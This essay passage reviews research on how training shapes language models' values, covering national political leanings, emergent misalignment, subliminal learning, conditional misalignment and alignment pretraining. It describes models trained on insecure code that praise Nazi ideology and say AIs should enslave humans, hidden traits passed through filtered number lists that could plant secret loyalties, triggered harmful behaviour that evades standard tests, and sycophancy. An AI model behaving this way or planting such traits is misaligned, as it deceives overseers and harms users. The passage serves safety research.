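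American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed from each other. Google's Gemini was among the most progressive of the 19 models.

This comparison changes both the company and the language, and a single model also gave different assessments in different languages. A Chinese model may lean as it does because its company wanted it to, or because it learned from more Chinese text. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that American models objected to unpaid internships as unequal treatment while Chinese models accepted them, but each model answered in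 its home language, and the study included only two models from each country.

Chinese companies also have a legal duty to shape what their models produce. In July 2023, several ministries issued rules for services that generate text, images and other content for the public in China. According to the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, Article 4 requires this content to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbids anything that undermines the socialist system. The official list of twelve values includes patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. A company could comply by blocking certain answers with a separate filter, without changing the model's own values.

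Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, used newer models. The models scored two technical policies from 0 to 100, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Chupilkin changed only which foreign power supposedly supported the policies. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average when the model gave only a score, and the second is the average when it also had to give a reason.

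| Model | US support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 / 74.8 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

The three American models gave policies lower scores when they had Chinese or Russian support. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, scored policies about the same whoever supported them, until it had to give a reason. Its score then fell by 23 points for policies with Chinese support, compared with about 10 for those with American support. This is hard to explain if a model simply shares its government's outlook. The test was small, with ten answers for each combination of policy and supporter, and Chupilkin could not tell which stage of training was responsible.

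Other research found that a model's country of origin did not predict its political position. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from five countries a questionnaire that Swiss members of parliament had also answered, and all 66 ended up close together, somewhat left of the parliament's centre. But the leftward lean depended on the type of question. When Barmettler asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with centrist parties. Grok, from the American company xAI, voted yes on only 3 of the 48, rejecting both progressive and conservative proposals.

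These findings are compatible because the studies asked about different subjects. The Swiss questionnaire covered matters such as the minimum wage, on which a Chinese company has little reason to want a different answer from an American one. Buyl and colleagues asked about people whom governments honour or jail. Models may therefore have a national outlook on some subjects and, probably because companies use similar text and methods, a shared outlook on others. None of these studies shows that a company chose its model's leanings.

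### One bad lesson

Researchers know more about faults that developers do not want, because they can create them deliberately. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the assistant did not mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazi ideology and assertions that AIs should enslave humans.

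The researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here means harmful or contrary to what the developers intended. After retraining, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of test questions about 20 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect was almost absent in weaker models, so it may become more of a problem as models improve.

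The effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters more than the code. With a model, researchers can keep the act the same and change the reason for it, whereas research on child soldiers could not separate violence that boys chose from violence that commanders forced on them.

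One likely explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains, and a narrow bad lesson brings out one of them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside a model that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening such patterns made the model's answers more or less harmful. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four models whose files are public. Adjusting single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. A search of a million web documents for the source of these patterns turned up recurring stories about villains and domination.

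This does not prove that removing such stories would prevent the problem. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial data in which the share of bad examples in pretraining made little difference to how widely misalignment spread from easy tasks, but mattered more for hard ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the bad lesson partly predicted which of its answers would later go wrong. A model therefore has something loosely like a temperament, which affects how it responds to bad teaching.

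### Traits hidden in numbers

A trait can also pass from one model to another through training data that does not mention it, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, they instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation, and trained a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

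Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it produce lists of numbers, and removed lists that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for copies trained on lists from aligned models. A copy trained on the insecure-code model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time.

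An inspector could read every one of these lessons and find nothing wrong. This is worse than parents locking their car doors in a poor neighbourhood, because an observer could at least see them do it. Someone who wanted to plant a secret loyalty might use lessons like these.

Subliminal learning mostly fails when the teacher and student started as different models, so the numbers do not seem to contain a message that any model could decode. It also fails when the student only sees the numbers in a conversation and does not train on them. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student start out identical, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher cannot move the student away from what the teacher has learned, whatever the training data is about. The proof does not show how large the change will be.

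Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was fragile in models whose files are public. LoRA is a way of retraining a model that takes less computing power because it leaves the original settings alone and adds a limited set of adjustments. The effect was usually strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model.

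Whether the student picked up its teacher's preference also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. One student was trained with an instruction that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, it mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite, in 97.9 percent of its answers. The figure fell to 13 percent with no instruction and to 0.9 percent with one that called it Qwen, the model's real name. OpenAI does not reveal how its retraining service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results for its models depend on the same conditions.

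### Retraining and what it can miss

Further training can quickly reverse emergent misalignment, at least on the usual tests, whereas no treatment for former fighters works as quickly or reliably. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of harmless training data was enough to correct a model, even when the data was unrelated to the fault.

Standard tests can miss harmful behaviour that remains after corrective training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then answered the standard questions almost normally, but some of the harmful answers came back when the researchers told it to format its answers like code. They found the same weakness in models trained on a mix of good and bad examples, and in models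 whose training gave a legitimate reason for the bad examples.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers when questions resemble the bad lessons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
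| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

A rate of 0.41 percent would still mean about 4,100 harmful answers in a million such conversations. The mixtures are more worrying because a real company's training data is likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones. The last row also weakens the finding that a legitimate reason prevents the harm. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers when a question came with a note about preparing a class, though GPT-4o hardly ever did.

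Some developers try to prevent such faults by adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with examples in which GPT-4.1 answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have. Models trained without the added instruction said their name was Hitler in 31 percent of answers to a question in the format of the training examples. When the training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, seven of ten models gave that name in at most 1 percent of answers. But when the researchers included the same instruction in the test, the figure was nearly 100 percent. The models often answered as Hitler even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

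A former fighter who was gentle at home and brutal whenever he heard gunfire would also do well in most surveys. Unlike the fighter, a model can be tested in thousands of situations before it is released. But its developer has to think of the right situations, which is hard without knowing what was wrong with the training data.

Retraining can also reduce one fault and increase another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 deliberately flawed models to answer related questions consistently, using seven versions of the method. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

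### Whether early training lasts longer

Several studies suggest that what a model learns in pretraining is harder to remove than what it learns later. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which further training quickly erased behaviour learned in post-training but had much less effect on behaviour learned in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two more papers with similar results. According to *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), mixing even a little post-training material into pretraining helps a model retain what it learns from that material.

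Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this directly by training small models from scratch and varying only the material about AI. About 1 percent of one model's training text was invented articles and stories in which an AI could have deceived people or seized power but behaved well. Another model got the same amount of material in which the AI behaved badly. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations.

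The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with good stories and 51 percent for the one trained with bad stories. All the models then went through identical post-training. When an opening instruction told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with good stories, so later training did not remove the effect of the good early material.

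The bad stories had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model's pretraining data contained many examples of it. But bad stories added only late in pretraining made the finished model behave worse.

Good stories did not have to come early either. In another comparison, the finished model chose badly 13.2 percent of the time when the stories ran throughout pretraining, and 15.2 percent when they appeared only in the final 1 percent of pretraining. This gives little support to the idea that models have anything like a formative childhood, but it is encouraging for developers, who would not have to start again to improve a model.

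The experiment has other limits. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, they only had to choose between two written options, and the post-training data mostly addressed other dangers. Good stories also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, so a good start may not prevent one bad lesson from harming a model's behavior more widely.

Later training can also unintentionally weaken good values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that had learned compassion for animals partway through training. Further training in helpfulness reduced their compassion scores below those of a model that had never had the compassion training, but further training in programming did not. The helpfulness training may have suppressed their compassion rather than erased it.

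Models can acquire the same trait at different stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows three models through training. In one, sycophancy was present from the first version the researchers could test. In another, it rose sharply in the middle of training, when the developers added text containing instructions. In the third, it stayed low until post-training. The timing depended on what the developers trained each model on, whereas a child's development follows a fairly fixed schedule.

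### Training without a childhood

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that an AI's safety depends on its trainers' competence. Betley and colleagues note that their first results surprised even researchers in the field. A company could therefore cause harm without anyone intending it, as happened in the Romanian institutions. It could accidentally include flawed code in the training data, add plenty of good examples, pass the standard tests and still release a model with a serious fault.

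The evidence that a model takes on its trainers' own values is weaker. Trainers can deliberately make a harmful model, but the villainous characters that emergent misalignment seems to bring out come from other people's writing and may resemble nobody at the company. A kind developer who trained a model on the whole internet would be relying on the values of millions of strangers as well as their own.

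Language models also pose a problem for Yudkowsky's argument that upbringing makes no difference to the kindness of a machine without human-like drives. Nobody gave these models such drives, yet changing a small part of their training made their answers much kinder or much crueller. This is probably because they had human writing to imitate, and the same training might have no effect on a machine that didn't.

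However, a model can imitate a kind person without valuing kindness. One that gives decent answers in ordinary English and harmful ones in the format of a computer program does not act on one stable set of values. People also behave differently in different company, but a change of format does not usually alter their values.

Tice and colleagues came closest to testing the "model raising" that Aydin and colleagues proposed, because they put moral examples into a model's earliest training text. But they did not arrange the text as one individual's experience or order it from simple lessons to harder ones, and the model neither had a parent nor needed care. The experiment supports choosing training text carefully, but it cannot show whether a brain-like AGI would respond to affection, a good example or a patient teacher.
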